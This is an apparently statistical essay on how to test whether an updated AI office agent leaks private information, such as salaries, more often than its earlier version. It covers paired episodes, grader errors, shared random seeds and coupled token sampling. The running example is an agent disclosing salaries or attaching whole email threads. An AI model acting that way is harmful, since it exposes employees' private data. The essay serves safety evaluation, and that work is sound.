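| Every episode has a 2% risk | 3.9% | 13,800 |
| One episode in 25 has a 50% risk | 2.0% | 7,800 |
| One episode in 37 has a 75% risk | 1.0% | 4,700 |
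| One episode in 50 always goes wrong | 0% | 1,600 |

In the first row, pairing saves no episodes because every episode is equally risky. Knowing which episode it is doesn't help predict a disclosure, so the two versions' results are unrelated. Pairing on scenarios helps only to the extent that some scenarios are much riskier than others.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a small retest in which the overall rejection rate hid noise in individual verdicts. Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. It rejected none of the valid counterparts either time, so all 18 of those verdicts matched. This is the pattern the formula predicts, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and zero when the model never rejects.

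Pairing also saves no episodes when the January version never commits the harm, a case that matters for safety. January's results are then all the same, so they can't be correlated with July's, and the two sample-size formulas both give 7.85(1 − δ)/δ. A new harm that appears in 0.5% of July's episodes would take about 1,600 episodes per version to detect, whether or not the versions share them.

### Why small test sets can't show small changes

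The formula relies on the normal approximation, which works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When the harm is rare, even a large test can have very few discordant pairs. In the no-noise case above, the company would expect only about eight discordant pairs among its 1,600.

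If five discordant pairs all go the same way, the exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, which is not significant, while six give 0.031. So the test needs at least six discordant pairs, and more if any go the other way. In the no-noise case, the company would get six or more about 79% of the time, so the formula's answer is still reasonable.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 40 probes at each memory size. Six pairs are 15% of 40, so no single comparison of two memory sizes could establish a change below 15 percentage points. The mid-p test needs only five pairs, which lowers the limit to 12.5 points.

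Sethi (2026) ran into this limit in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a study of software that decides when a language model should retry a question. With 60 tasks per benchmark, the test had a 7.9% chance of detecting an improvement in 5% of outcomes. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks for an improvement of that size, 78 for a 10-point improvement and 800 for a 1-point improvement. These figures assume that every changed outcome is an improvement, so the number of tasks needed scales roughly as 1/δ, where δ is the size of the improvement. Testing an agent that improves some outcomes and worsens others would take more tasks.

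Sethi also found that one comparison could never have succeeded. The model got only four of 60 maths problems wrong at first, so software that replaces wrong answers could produce at most four improvements, but the test needed six. A company testing a fix for its office agent on 60 episodes could make the same mistake. At a harm rate of 2%, those episodes would contain about one disclosure to prevent, and it would take 300 episodes to expect six.

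When changes go in both directions, the number of discordant pairs needed depends on how evenly the changes split. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that the exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a three-to-one split reliably. It raised one test from 30 pairs to 50 for this reason, but 50 is enough only if at least 60% of the pairs are discordant. For the office agent with a 1% noise floor, the expected split is two to one, and 4,700 pairs produce about 70 discordant ones.

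The same number of test items can therefore give strong evidence in one comparison and weak evidence in another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about systems that answer questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the model's input raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and a different way of selecting frames raised it by 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The 3.0-point gain was more informative because adding evidence changed far fewer answers (2.5% to 7.5% of pairs were discordant).

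### How much pairing has saved in practice

Kotawala measured the saving using public results from five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing each model with every other on four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons. Pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. The middle half of the factors fell between 1.60 and 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. The factors closely matched 1/(1 − ρ).

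Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the scores of leading models of the time on popular benchmarks. At those correlations, an unpaired comparison needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as many episodes as a paired one. Wang compared many more pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. That is about half the variance for separate samples, so pairing roughly halves the number of episodes needed.

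If the same rule held for disclosures, the company would need around 7,000 pairs. But all three sources measured correct answers, and most compared different models. Two versions of one agent should have more in common, which would raise the correlation, but a rare harm may lower it by depending mostly on chance within each episode. The company will have to measure its own noise floor to know which effect is larger.

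The saving also has an upper limit, because two versions with different harm rates must disagree on some episodes. For rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, Kotawala's formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.89, so pairing can reduce the number of episodes needed by a factor of at most about nine.

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives about half the right sample size. It multiplies the result of a single-model variance formula by 1 − ρ, but the difference between two models contains noise from both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation ρ of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

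Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 published comparisons used a benchmark with too few questions for 80% power at the observed gap. In one of them, two models differed by 0.46 points, close to the size of the office agent's change. The benchmark had 10,042 questions, about half the number it needed, and the p-value was 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test.

### Replaying each episode several times

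The company can also run each version several times on each episode and average the results. Miller's formula shows what this gains. Let ω² be the variance, across episodes, of the true difference between the two versions' risks, and σ² the combined variance from luck within an episode. With K runs of each version per episode, the required number of episodes is

n = 7.85 (ω² + σ²/K) / δ²

Repeating the runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose the update turns 0.5% of episodes from safe to always harmful, and the 1% noise floor comes from the other episodes. With one run of each version, the company needs 4,700 episodes and 9,400 runs. With two runs of each, it needs about 3,100 episodes but 12,500 runs, and with five it needs 2,200 episodes and 22,000 runs. It needs at least 1,600 episodes however many times it repeats the runs.

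If suitable episodes are plentiful, the company should run more of them, once per version. Repeats make sense if episodes are scarce or take a lot of resources to restore. The disadvantage of repeats is also smaller if the update raises the risk by a similar small amount in many episodes, because ω² is then close to zero and running an old episode again improves the estimate nearly as much as running a new one.

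Wang's results suggest that repeats can help a lot when two versions are closely related. In one case, Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Chance variation within a task contributed about six times as much to the standard error as real differences between tasks. Averaging results over five successive checkpoints of each run raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant, to 3.5.

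Miller advises against removing the luck by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely word. This can change the average as well as the noise. If the office agent discloses a salary in 2% of runs on some request, it might never do so at temperature zero, and a rise to 2.5% would then be invisible.

### Episodes that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume independent episodes. But the office agent may handle 20 messages in one thread, or hundreds of requests from one employee, and a single saved note can change its behaviour in all of them. Those episodes provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

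The correction multiplies the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation between paired differences within a group. Suppose the company's 4,700 episodes include 50 from each of 94 employees, and r is only 0.02. The multiplier is 1.98, so the company needs about 9,300 episodes. If it took five episodes from each of about a thousand employees instead, the multiplier would be 1.08 and about 5,100 episodes would be enough.

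The correlation r concerns the differences between versions, which may be less clustered than the harm itself. For example, if both versions always mishandle a thread, every difference in that thread is zero. Grouping matters when the update affects some groups and not others, such as when a note about attaching whole threads applies only to the sales team.

Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, shows how much this can vary. Comparing the models ranked fourth and fifth required 432 questions when the questions were treated as independent. But the gap between the models came mostly from certain subjects, and with r at 0.036 and about 859 questions per subject, the requirement rose to 13,621. The median multiplier over nine such comparisons was only 1.88, and two of them showed no increase. With just 14 subjects, the individual estimates are rough.

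Repeated runs of one episode also form a group. If the company replays 500 episodes ten times each, it can't analyse the results as 5,000 independent pairs. It should first average the runs within each episode.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The grader that labels episodes as harmful or harmless is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose that, for both versions, it catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes. The measured effect then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.445 points, because the grader misses 10% of the extra disclosures and would have flagged 1% of those episodes even without a disclosure.

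False alarms are a bigger problem. Most episodes are harmless, so a 1% false alarm rate on each run adds almost two percentage points of discordant pairs if the errors are independent. With the 1% noise floor from before, 3.5% of pairs now appear discordant, and the company needs about 14,000 pairs instead of 4,700. Pairing still helps, because separate samples with the same grader would need about 23,000 episodes per version. If the grader makes the same mistake on both runs, the error cancels. When the two versions behave identically, the company can ensure this by grading the episode once and using the verdict for both.

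Errors that differ between versions are worse, because they bias the result. Suppose the July version writes longer replies, which raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.5%. That alone would produce an apparent rise of about half a point, as large as the real effect. Or suppose the July version's disclosures are harder to spot, so the grader catches 72% of them, compared with 90% of January's. It would then find disclosures in 1.8% of episodes for both versions, and the increase would disappear. Running more episodes would not remove either bias, and would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

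People can check the false alarms by reading the discordant pairs without knowing which version produced which run. About 165 of 4,700 pairs would be discordant, which is few enough to read. The check is worthwhile because the human annotator in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues agreed with only half of the judge's attributions to memory.

Missed disclosures are harder to find because most of them are in pairs that the grader marked harmless on both sides. If the grader misses a tenth of the July version's disclosures, a random sample of 500 July episodes would contain only one or two missed disclosures. A better test is to insert known disclosures into harmless replies from each version and count how many the grader detects.

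*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for models that grade recorded speech. The researchers deliberately damaged audio clips and compared the judge with human raters across 48 combinations of defect and rating category. In two combinations, the humans flagged all eight clips and the judge flagged none. In three others, every disagreement went in the same direction, but there were too few clips for the exact test to confirm a difference. Because a grader can be good on average and still miss one kind of failure entirely, the company should insert many kinds of disclosure, including indirect ones an agent might make by attaching a whole thread.

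## Giving both versions the same luck in the environment

Running both versions on the same episodes cancels out differences in episode difficulty, but not chance events during a run. The office agent's mailbox search may time out, for example. In a sandbox, a program may also play the colleague who answers the agent's questions, and its answers may vary from run to run. If the search times out only for the July version, and it then attaches the whole thread because it couldn't find the single message it needed, the company will record a disclosure caused by bad luck.

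The sandbox software generates this luck, so the company can give both versions the same random draws. This method, called *common random numbers*, makes luck affect both versions alike.

### Where the method comes from, and when it is sure to help

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to computer simulations of the 1950s. An engineer comparing two layouts for a bank counter simulates both with the same customers, who arrive at the same times and need the same amount of service in both runs. Otherwise, one layout could look better just because fewer customers happened to walk in.

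A random number generator is a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The simulation uses these numbers to decide what happens. For example, a sandbox might draw a number between 0 and 1 for each search and make the search time out if the number is below 0.05.

Sharing random draws between the two versions is a coupling, meaning that each version is still as likely to meet a timeout as it would be with separate draws. Sharing affects the correlation between the two results but not their average difference.

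Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, worked out when the correlation is certain to go the right way. The main condition is that both results respond to each draw in the same direction. If a higher number can only delay things in both systems, the results can't be negatively correlated, so sharing the draws never does worse than drawing separately. A queue with one server meets this condition. Customer number n leaves at time

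D_n = S_n + max(A_n, D_{n−1})

where S_n is how long the service takes, A_n is when the customer arrives and D_{n−1} is when the previous customer leaves. A longer service or a later arrival can delay departures but never bring one forward.

The guarantee fails if two kinds of customers share the server and the study tracks them separately. When the first kind arrives faster, the second kind waits longer, so the same draw can help one and hurt the other. Glasserman and Yao warn that common random numbers may then increase the variance, and advise checking what happens when events change order. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, had already found such an increase in an inventory simulation.

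### An example where shared luck doubles the variance

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the mailbox search times out in half of all runs of one episode. The January version attaches the whole thread only after a timeout. The July version has learned to stop and ask after a timeout, but it attaches the whole thread when the search works. Each version discloses something in half of its runs, so the true effect on this episode is zero.

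| | July's result minus January's | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 0 in half of the pairs, +1 in a quarter, −1 in a quarter | 0.5 |
| Same draw | +1 in half of the pairs, −1 in the other half | 1.0 |

Sharing the draw doubles the variance, so the company would need twice as many pairs to learn the same amount.

Over the whole test, the damage is limited because disclosures are rare. Even in the worst case, the company needs only slightly more episodes than it would with separate samples. But shared luck can cancel the savings from sharing episodes. In the earlier case where one episode in 25 has a 50% risk, the company needed 7,800 pairs with separate draws. It would need 14,100 if all of those risky episodes behaved like the one in the table.

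I don't expect many episodes to behave this way, since a timeout usually hurts both versions, but the company can check. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (Adewunmi and Aickelin, 2013) repeats a textbook warning that only a rerun without common random numbers can show whether using them helped.

That is too strict, because the correlation between paired results already shows how much pairing reduced the variance overall. It can't separate the effect of shared luck from that of shared episodes, though. To do that, the company could rerun a few hundred risky episodes with separate random draws for each version and check whether the share of discordant pairs rises.

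Adewunmi and Aickelin also tested the technique on simulations of a small factory and a call centre, where it gave the largest reduction in variance on only one of six measures. But they appear to have compared the spread of each measure by itself, whereas common random numbers reduce the spread of the difference between two systems.

### How one extra call puts two runs out of step

Giving both runs the same seed is not enough. If the sandbox takes all its random numbers from a single sequence, and the July version searches twice where the January version searches once, the extra search can use up a number and leave the two runs with different numbers from then on.

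| Draw | Use in the January run | Use in the July run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Does the first search time out? | Does the first search time out? |
| 0.03 | Does opening the thread fail? | Does the second search time out? |
| 0.88 | How does the colleague answer? | Does opening the thread fail? |
| 0.42 | Does sending the reply fail? | How does the colleague answer? |

The low second number stops the January version from opening the thread, but the July version only loses a search. From then on, every number serves a different purpose in the two runs, so the runs are about as unrelated as two with different seeds, even though they share one. *Synchronisation* means making each random draw serve the same purpose in both runs.

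Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate the problem with an epidemic simulation that includes a placebo vaccine. The simulation draws a random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine prevents an infection. Because the placebo never works, adding it should change nothing. But the extra draws shift all the later ones, so people recover at different times and meet different contacts than in the run without the vaccine.

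Buffalo and colleagues point out that the average over many seeds is still correct in both scenarios. If the office agent's paired runs fall out of step, the estimated effect is therefore noisier but not biased, and the company needs more runs than it had planned.

Misalignment can also spread from one episode to the next if the generator keeps running between them. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) compares planning methods, some of which learn across episodes, in simulated tasks such as pushing an object to a goal. For some comparisons, the researchers restarted the generators at the beginning of every episode, which limits any misalignment to the episode where it began.

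A change in the test software can have the same effect. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a coding agent that replaced part of an experiment with code that ran the problems one after another. The seed was the same, but the problems no longer got the same random numbers as in the saved baseline. The agent had to restore a separate seed for each problem and run the comparison again.

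### Keying each draw to its purpose

The traditional remedy is to use a separate random sequence for each type of event, such as one for search timeouts and another for the colleague's answers. An extra search then doesn't change the colleague's answers. Glasserman and Yao proved that if two systems are similar enough, matching draws to events in this way is better than any other assignment that makes a difference to the result. Their proof assumes that a small change in the system changes its output only slightly, which isn't always true of an agent. In their inventory experiments, Wright and Ramsay found that separate sequences usually, but not always, reduced the variance most.

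Separate sequences can still pair unrelated events within each type. If the July version makes an extra search at the start, its second search gets the same number as the January version's second search, which may have been for something else.

Buffalo and colleagues therefore do away with sequences and calculate each number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

U_e = g(s, label of event e)

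Here s is the seed, and g is a function that always returns the same number for the same label and unrelated-looking numbers for different labels. The order in which the simulation draws the numbers no longer affects their values.

*ReForge* (2026) demonstrates this in two video-streaming simulators. One runs 50 environments at once on a graphics processor and the other runs them one at a time, so they use random numbers in different orders. The researchers calculated each random number from the seed, environment, episode and video segment. In all 12 comparisons, every episode scored the same on both simulators.

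For an agent, the difficult part is choosing the label. An obvious choice is the episode, the step and the purpose, such as "episode 312, step 3, opening a thread". This works as long as both versions do the same things at the same steps, even if one uses more random numbers within a step. But if the July version adds a search at step 2, it opens the thread at step 4 and gets a different number.

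The label must not depend on what happened earlier in the run, so the company could build it from the request itself, as in "episode 312, open thread 88, first attempt". Without the attempt number, every retry of a failed request would get the same draw and fail too. Searches are harder to label because the two versions may word the same search differently. The company could instead decide in advance at which minutes of the episode the search tool is down, so that the wording makes no difference.

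Some events happen in only one run. If only the July version writes to a colleague, the colleague's answer has no counterpart in the January run. Labelled draws at least keep that answer from changing the random numbers used for other events.

The company can also run a test based on the placebo vaccine. It replaces the model with a fixed script, runs an episode, then runs it again with a harmless extra call, such as checking the time. If anything else changes, the two runs are not using the same random draws for the same events. If nothing else changes, that is weaker evidence that the draws match, because the extra call may not have used the faulty part.

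### How much synchronisation saved in disease models

Klein and colleagues built synchronised random draws into Starsim, a program that simulates disease person by person. Each kind of decision, such as whether someone gets infected, has its own sequence of random numbers. At every time step, the program moves each sequence to a position that depends only on the step, then draws a list of numbers from which each person takes the one at a fixed place. To decide whether one person infects another, the program combines those two people's numbers, so adding a third person doesn't change the result of that combination.

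They compared this with the usual single sequence of random numbers. Both methods used the same seeds for the scenarios being compared, so the savings below come from synchronisation and not just from sharing a seed. The table shows how many times more simulation runs the single sequence needed to reach the same precision.

| Simulation | Outcome | Few people treated | Most people treated |
|---|---|---|---|
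| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth (10% or 90% coverage) | Mothers' deaths | 38 | 3 |
| | Births | 14,000 | 1,800 |
| Vaccination in an epidemic (5% or 90% coverage) | Infections | More than 10 | About 1.2 |

Synchronisation reduced the number of runs needed most when the change was small, which is encouraging for a company trying to detect a change of half a percentage point. The benefit shrank as the effects spread. In a third simulation, of male circumcision to prevent HIV, synchronisation cut the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 five years after the programmes diverged, but only by 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50. By then the programme had affected most of the simulated population.

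With the single sequence, many of the HIV runs seemed to show that continuing the programme caused infections. Few did so with synchronised draws.

Giving both versions the same luck will probably help less with agents than it did in these simulations. Simulated people follow fixed rules and react mainly to their own contacts, so a small change can stay local for years. A language model reads the whole record before each action, so one different line can affect everything it does afterwards.

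### Shared seeds in an economic simulation

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested shared seeds in TaxAI, a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy by trial and error. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both, and repeated this for three goals. The table gives the correlation between the paired results.

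| The government's goal | GDP per person | Inequality of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.951 | 0.910 |
| Both | 0.993 | 0.963 |

When the government pursued both goals, pairing made the confidence interval for GDP per person ten times narrower, which would otherwise take about 100 times as many runs. Pairing also changed the conclusion about wealth inequality, which basic income appeared to reduce, because only the paired interval excluded zero.

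Pairing helped much less with other outcomes. For inequality of wealth under the GDP goal, it narrowed the interval by about 42%, as much as doing 2.9 times as many runs would. For taxes as a share of GDP under the inequality goal, it narrowed the interval by about 40%, equivalent to 2.7 times as many runs. Both intervals still included zero. The correlation therefore depends on the outcome as well as the system, so the company can't assume that a high correlation for completed tasks also holds for disclosures.

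Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards a particular kind of tax policy, and that adding basic income changes only the details. The difference in GDP per person between two policies with the same seed was typically 6% to 15% of the difference between policies with different seeds. For inequality of wealth, the figure was 52% to 67%.

These correlations are a poor predictor of those for the office agent. In TaxAI, the seeds controlled training as well as testing. The January and July versions of the office agent are already frozen and come from a single real history, so replay can give them the same luck only during the test.

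### Replaying failed runs in AppWorld

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examines how well an agent environment reproduces its earlier behaviour. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, such as a phone, an email service and a music player, which agents operate by writing code. From 147 runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, Liu and Lu took all 71 that failed and re-executed the recorded code without calling any model.

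They replayed the 71 runs in two ways. The first used only the declared settings, including the seed, and the second also reset the random number generator to that seed before each interaction. A replay counted as successful if the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict all matched the original twice in a row. The declared settings alone reproduced 42 runs, and adding the resets reproduced 68.

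The difference came almost entirely from runs that logged in more than once. Both methods reproduced all 41 runs with at most one login. Of the other 30, the declared settings reproduced one and resetting reproduced 27. AppWorld uses a random number to set the expiry time of a login token (a code that proves the user has logged in), and these times appeared in the output.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
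|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The gap of 26 runs shrank to four when printed text was ignored, and disappeared when only the verdict counted. In those four runs, the phone app's data itself differed, including its password reset codes. One run never finished in time under either method.

A different expiry time is harmless if the company only wants to know whether the same code leaves the mailbox in the same state. But when the company compares live versions, the strict row is the safer guide, because the agent reads the printed text and may react to it.

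Two fully matched copies can still behave differently later. In one run, both methods passed every check and left identical data, but their generators had reached different positions. Liu and Lu then sent both copies the same request for a password reset code. The copies gave matching responses but stored different data. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same position before the request, the difference disappeared.

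Resetting to the same seed before every step also causes a problem, because each step then starts with the same random number. In that same run, the agent's 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings but the same token every time with resets. (The original log also shows only one.) Logging out therefore cancelled the only token, and a later attempt to use it failed. In a sandbox with a 5% timeout rate, resets could make every search in an episode time out, or none. Labelled draws avoid this because each request gets its own number.

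### Copies that agree with each other and are still wrong

To replay an episode from a middle step, the company needs a snapshot, a saved copy of the state at that step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether a restored snapshot continues as the original run did. It used AgentCE-Bench, an agent test environment where tool calls can fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that only the environment's luck could vary.

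They took snapshots at 24 points and compared each restored copy with its saved original using a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. All the hashes matched, but when they let five copies of each snapshot continue without a common seed, the copies differed at 17 of the 24 points with a 5% failure rate, and at 22 with a 20% rate. The snapshot contained the task, the messages and the counters, but not the random number generator's position in its sequence.

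An obvious repair is to start every copy with the seed of the original run. The next table shows why that doesn't work.

| Comparison | Points that differed, 5% failures | Points that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies with the same seed, compared with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Copy with the same seed, compared with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Copy with the generator's position restored, compared with the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

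The copies agreed with each other because they all started at the beginning of the sequence. The original run had already used some of the numbers before the snapshot, so it continued from further along. The seed hardly helped, because with unrelated sequences Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected differences at about 11 and 20 points. A check that only compares copies can't detect a fault they all share. To detect one, the copies must be compared with a run that doesn't come from the snapshot, such as the original or a new run that repeats the recorded steps from the start. The repeated runs matched the original at all 24 points.

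The final grade didn't change in any of these tests, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A company that compared only grades would have seen no problem. The experiment doesn't show how much a real agent's behaviour would change, but a language model that receives an error message may try something else instead of repeating the call.

If the company starts the January and July versions from copies with the same wrong position, the comparison is still fair, because both versions get the same luck and it doesn't have to match the original run's. A shared fault does more damage when it affects something other than luck. In AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring saved database files had no effect until they cleared the copies held in memory, and the software gave no error. A fault like this could leave both versions of the office agent working in the same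 wrong mailbox, and the company might conclude that the agent hadn't changed.

The company should also use a different seed for each episode. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp used one fixed seed throughout, the 24 points produced only four different patterns of luck. If a fixed seed gave no timeouts early in the sequence, thousands of episodes could run without testing how either version handles a timeout.

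*ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memories, records a fingerprint of the tools, seed and planned environment changes at the start of each run, and compares only runs with equal fingerprints. This gives the runs the same luck in the environment, but the servers that run the model can still give different answers to the same input. The study therefore bases its claims on differences across many seeds rather than on any single run.

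## Sharing the language model's own random choices

The sandbox controls the randomness in the environment, but the agent's language model adds its own. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. Software called a sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

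Suppose the office agent is answering a supplier and has written "I'm attaching the". To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only three words can come next.

| Next word | January version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| message | 50% | 45% |
| thread | 30% | 35% |
| summary | 20% | 20% |

If the sampler draws separately for each version, the two versions pick different words in 63% of runs, even though the update moved only five percentage points of probability. Sharing the draws can reduce this to 5% or 6%, depending on how the sampler turns random numbers into words.

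### Two ways to turn random numbers into words

Inverse-transform sampling picks a random point on a line from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example with four actions. If the actions are placed along the line in the order "message", "thread", "summary", the January version picks "message" when the point is below 0.50, and the July version picks it when the point is below 0.45. Both versions pick "summary" when the point is above 0.80. They differ only when the point is between 0.45 and 0.50, which happens in 5% of draws.

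In the order message, summary, thread, a second boundary also moves, because "summary" ends at 0.70 for the January version and at 0.65 for the July version. Together, the two shifts make the versions differ in 10% of draws. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, in an order that has little to do with their meaning. If a token near the start of the list loses probability and one near the end gains it, every boundary in between moves, so a small update can cause many disagreements.

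The Gumbel-max method doesn't depend on the order in which the words are listed. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, so the method picks each word with exactly the probability the model gave it. The table shows one draw.

| Next word | Shared random number | January total | July total |
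|---|---|---|---|
| message | 0.20 | −0.69 + 0.20 = **−0.49** | −0.80 + 0.20 = −0.60 |
| thread | 0.60 | −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60 | −1.05 + 0.60 = **−0.45** |
| summary | −0.30 | −1.61 − 0.30 = −1.91 | −1.61 − 0.30 = −1.91 |

Here the January version writes "message" and the July version writes "thread". This draw is unusual because the number for "thread" has to exceed the number for "message" by between 0.25 and 0.51, and the number for "summary" has to be too low for either version to pick it. Over all draws, the versions pick different words 6.0% of the time. In about 1% of draws, the January version writes "message" and the July version writes "summary". In another 1%, the January version writes "summary" and the July version writes "thread", so both versions write "summary" in 20% of draws.

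Reusing random numbers can help with either method. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two by generating alternative versions of Llama 3 8B's outputs. With both methods, reusing the original random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than fresh numbers did. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes software that records the Gumbel numbers behind a piece of student writing, changes the model's input, and generates the text again with the same numbers. An agent's new notes also change the model's input, so the same procedure could apply to them.

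### How little two versions can disagree

The five points of probability that moved in the example are the *total variation distance* between the two versions at that step. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities and halve the sum: (5 + 5 + 0)/2 = 5 points. For probabilities p_i and q_i, the formula is

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

No coupling can make the versions disagree in fewer than 5% of draws. They can both pick "message" in at most 45% of draws, because the July version picks it only 45% of the time. They can both pick "thread" in at most 30% and "summary" in at most 20%, so they agree in at most 95% of draws.

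A tester can always reach this minimum by making the July version's choice depend on the January version's. If the January version picks "message", the tester keeps that word for the July version 90% of the time and replaces it with "thread" otherwise. If the January version picks "thread" or "summary", the tester always keeps that word. This gives the July version the right probabilities, but its text depends on which version it is compared with, so a comparison with an April version would require new July runs.

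With Gumbel-max, each run depends only on the version and the random numbers, so the tester can reuse it in any comparison. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, calculated what this independence costs. The probability that the two versions agree is

Σ_j 1 / Σ_i max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)

where j runs over the words that both versions can pick. They prove that this is at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), so the versions disagree in at most 2TV/(1 + TV) of draws, which is less than twice the minimum. In the example, the minimum is 5.0%, the actual rate is 6.0% and the upper bound is 9.5%. With only two possible words, Gumbel-max reaches the minimum exactly.

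No other method that keeps the runs independent in this way can guarantee a better bound. An example with three versions shows why. Each version chooses evenly between two of three words, and each leaves out a different word. No word is available to all three versions, so at most one of the three pairs can match on any draw. At least one pair therefore agrees no more than a third of the time, even though its total variation distance would allow agreement half the time.

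With real models, Gumbel-max often does better than the bound. Daliri and colleagues took next-token probabilities from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, at 32 positions in each of several replies. They drew 20,000 pairs of tokens at each position, and agreement was often close to the best possible.

A small update can therefore, in principle, produce few disagreements at each step. If it moves 0.1% of the probability, Gumbel-max gives the two versions different tokens in 0.1% to 0.2% of draws. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measured how far training moves these probabilities in practice. The team took maths solutions written by a model after reinforcement learning and calculated the next-token probabilities at every position before and after training. The probabilities barely changed at over 83% of positions with one reinforcement learning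 method and over 98% with a stricter one. Training the model to imitate example texts changed them at many more positions.

When the team inserted a small share of the trained model's token choices into the original model's solutions, accuracy rose to the trained model's level, so the few changed positions mattered. The experiments used maths problems and models whose weights had changed, so an agent that has only gathered new notes may show a different pattern. Even a small chance of disagreement at each token adds up over a long reply, and once the texts differ, the two versions' later tokens depend on different inputs.

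### Why the same seed may not give the same draws

The simplest way to share the random numbers is to run both versions with the same seed, but whether this works depends on the software. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives each request that has its own seed a separate random number generator. At each step, the generator draws one number for every token in the vocabulary. vLLM divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the highest ratio, which is the Gumbel-max method without the logarithms. Two versions with the same seed therefore get the same numbers at the same step of their replies.

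Hugging Face's generation function instead draws random numbers for a whole batch of requests at once. An episode's random numbers then depend on which other requests are in the batch, so the same episode can get different numbers in two runs with the same seed.

Matching also fails if the versions number their tokens differently, because a number that favours "thread" in one may favour an unrelated word in the other. This shouldn't affect the office agent, whose underlying model has stayed the same. Speculative decoding is a less obvious problem. It speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. As Daliri and colleagues point out, a different draft model can change the final text even when the seed and the large model are the same. The company should use the same draft model for both versions or turn the feature off.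 (Rounding errors on the server can also change a token, which is the subject of the next section.)

As with the luck in the environment, each episode needs its own seed, which both versions share. This is easy to get wrong in vLLM, because a single settings object with a seed applies that seed to every request in the batch, so they all get the same random numbers. When Liu and Han used one seed for the whole batch with five models, 6% to 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text, even though the prompts were different. With a seed for each request, at most 0.3% did.

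*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that such a shared seed can also distort test results. In 12 experiments, models answered sets of questions many times with a new seed for every answer, and Ali found no sign that questions tended to be right or wrong together. They did tend to be when all the questions in one pass shared a seed, because a random number that favours the answer "B" at one step favours it for every question at that step. If the office agent's 4,700 episodes shared one seed, a single lucky draw could affect many of them, and the usual formula would make the result look more precise than it is.

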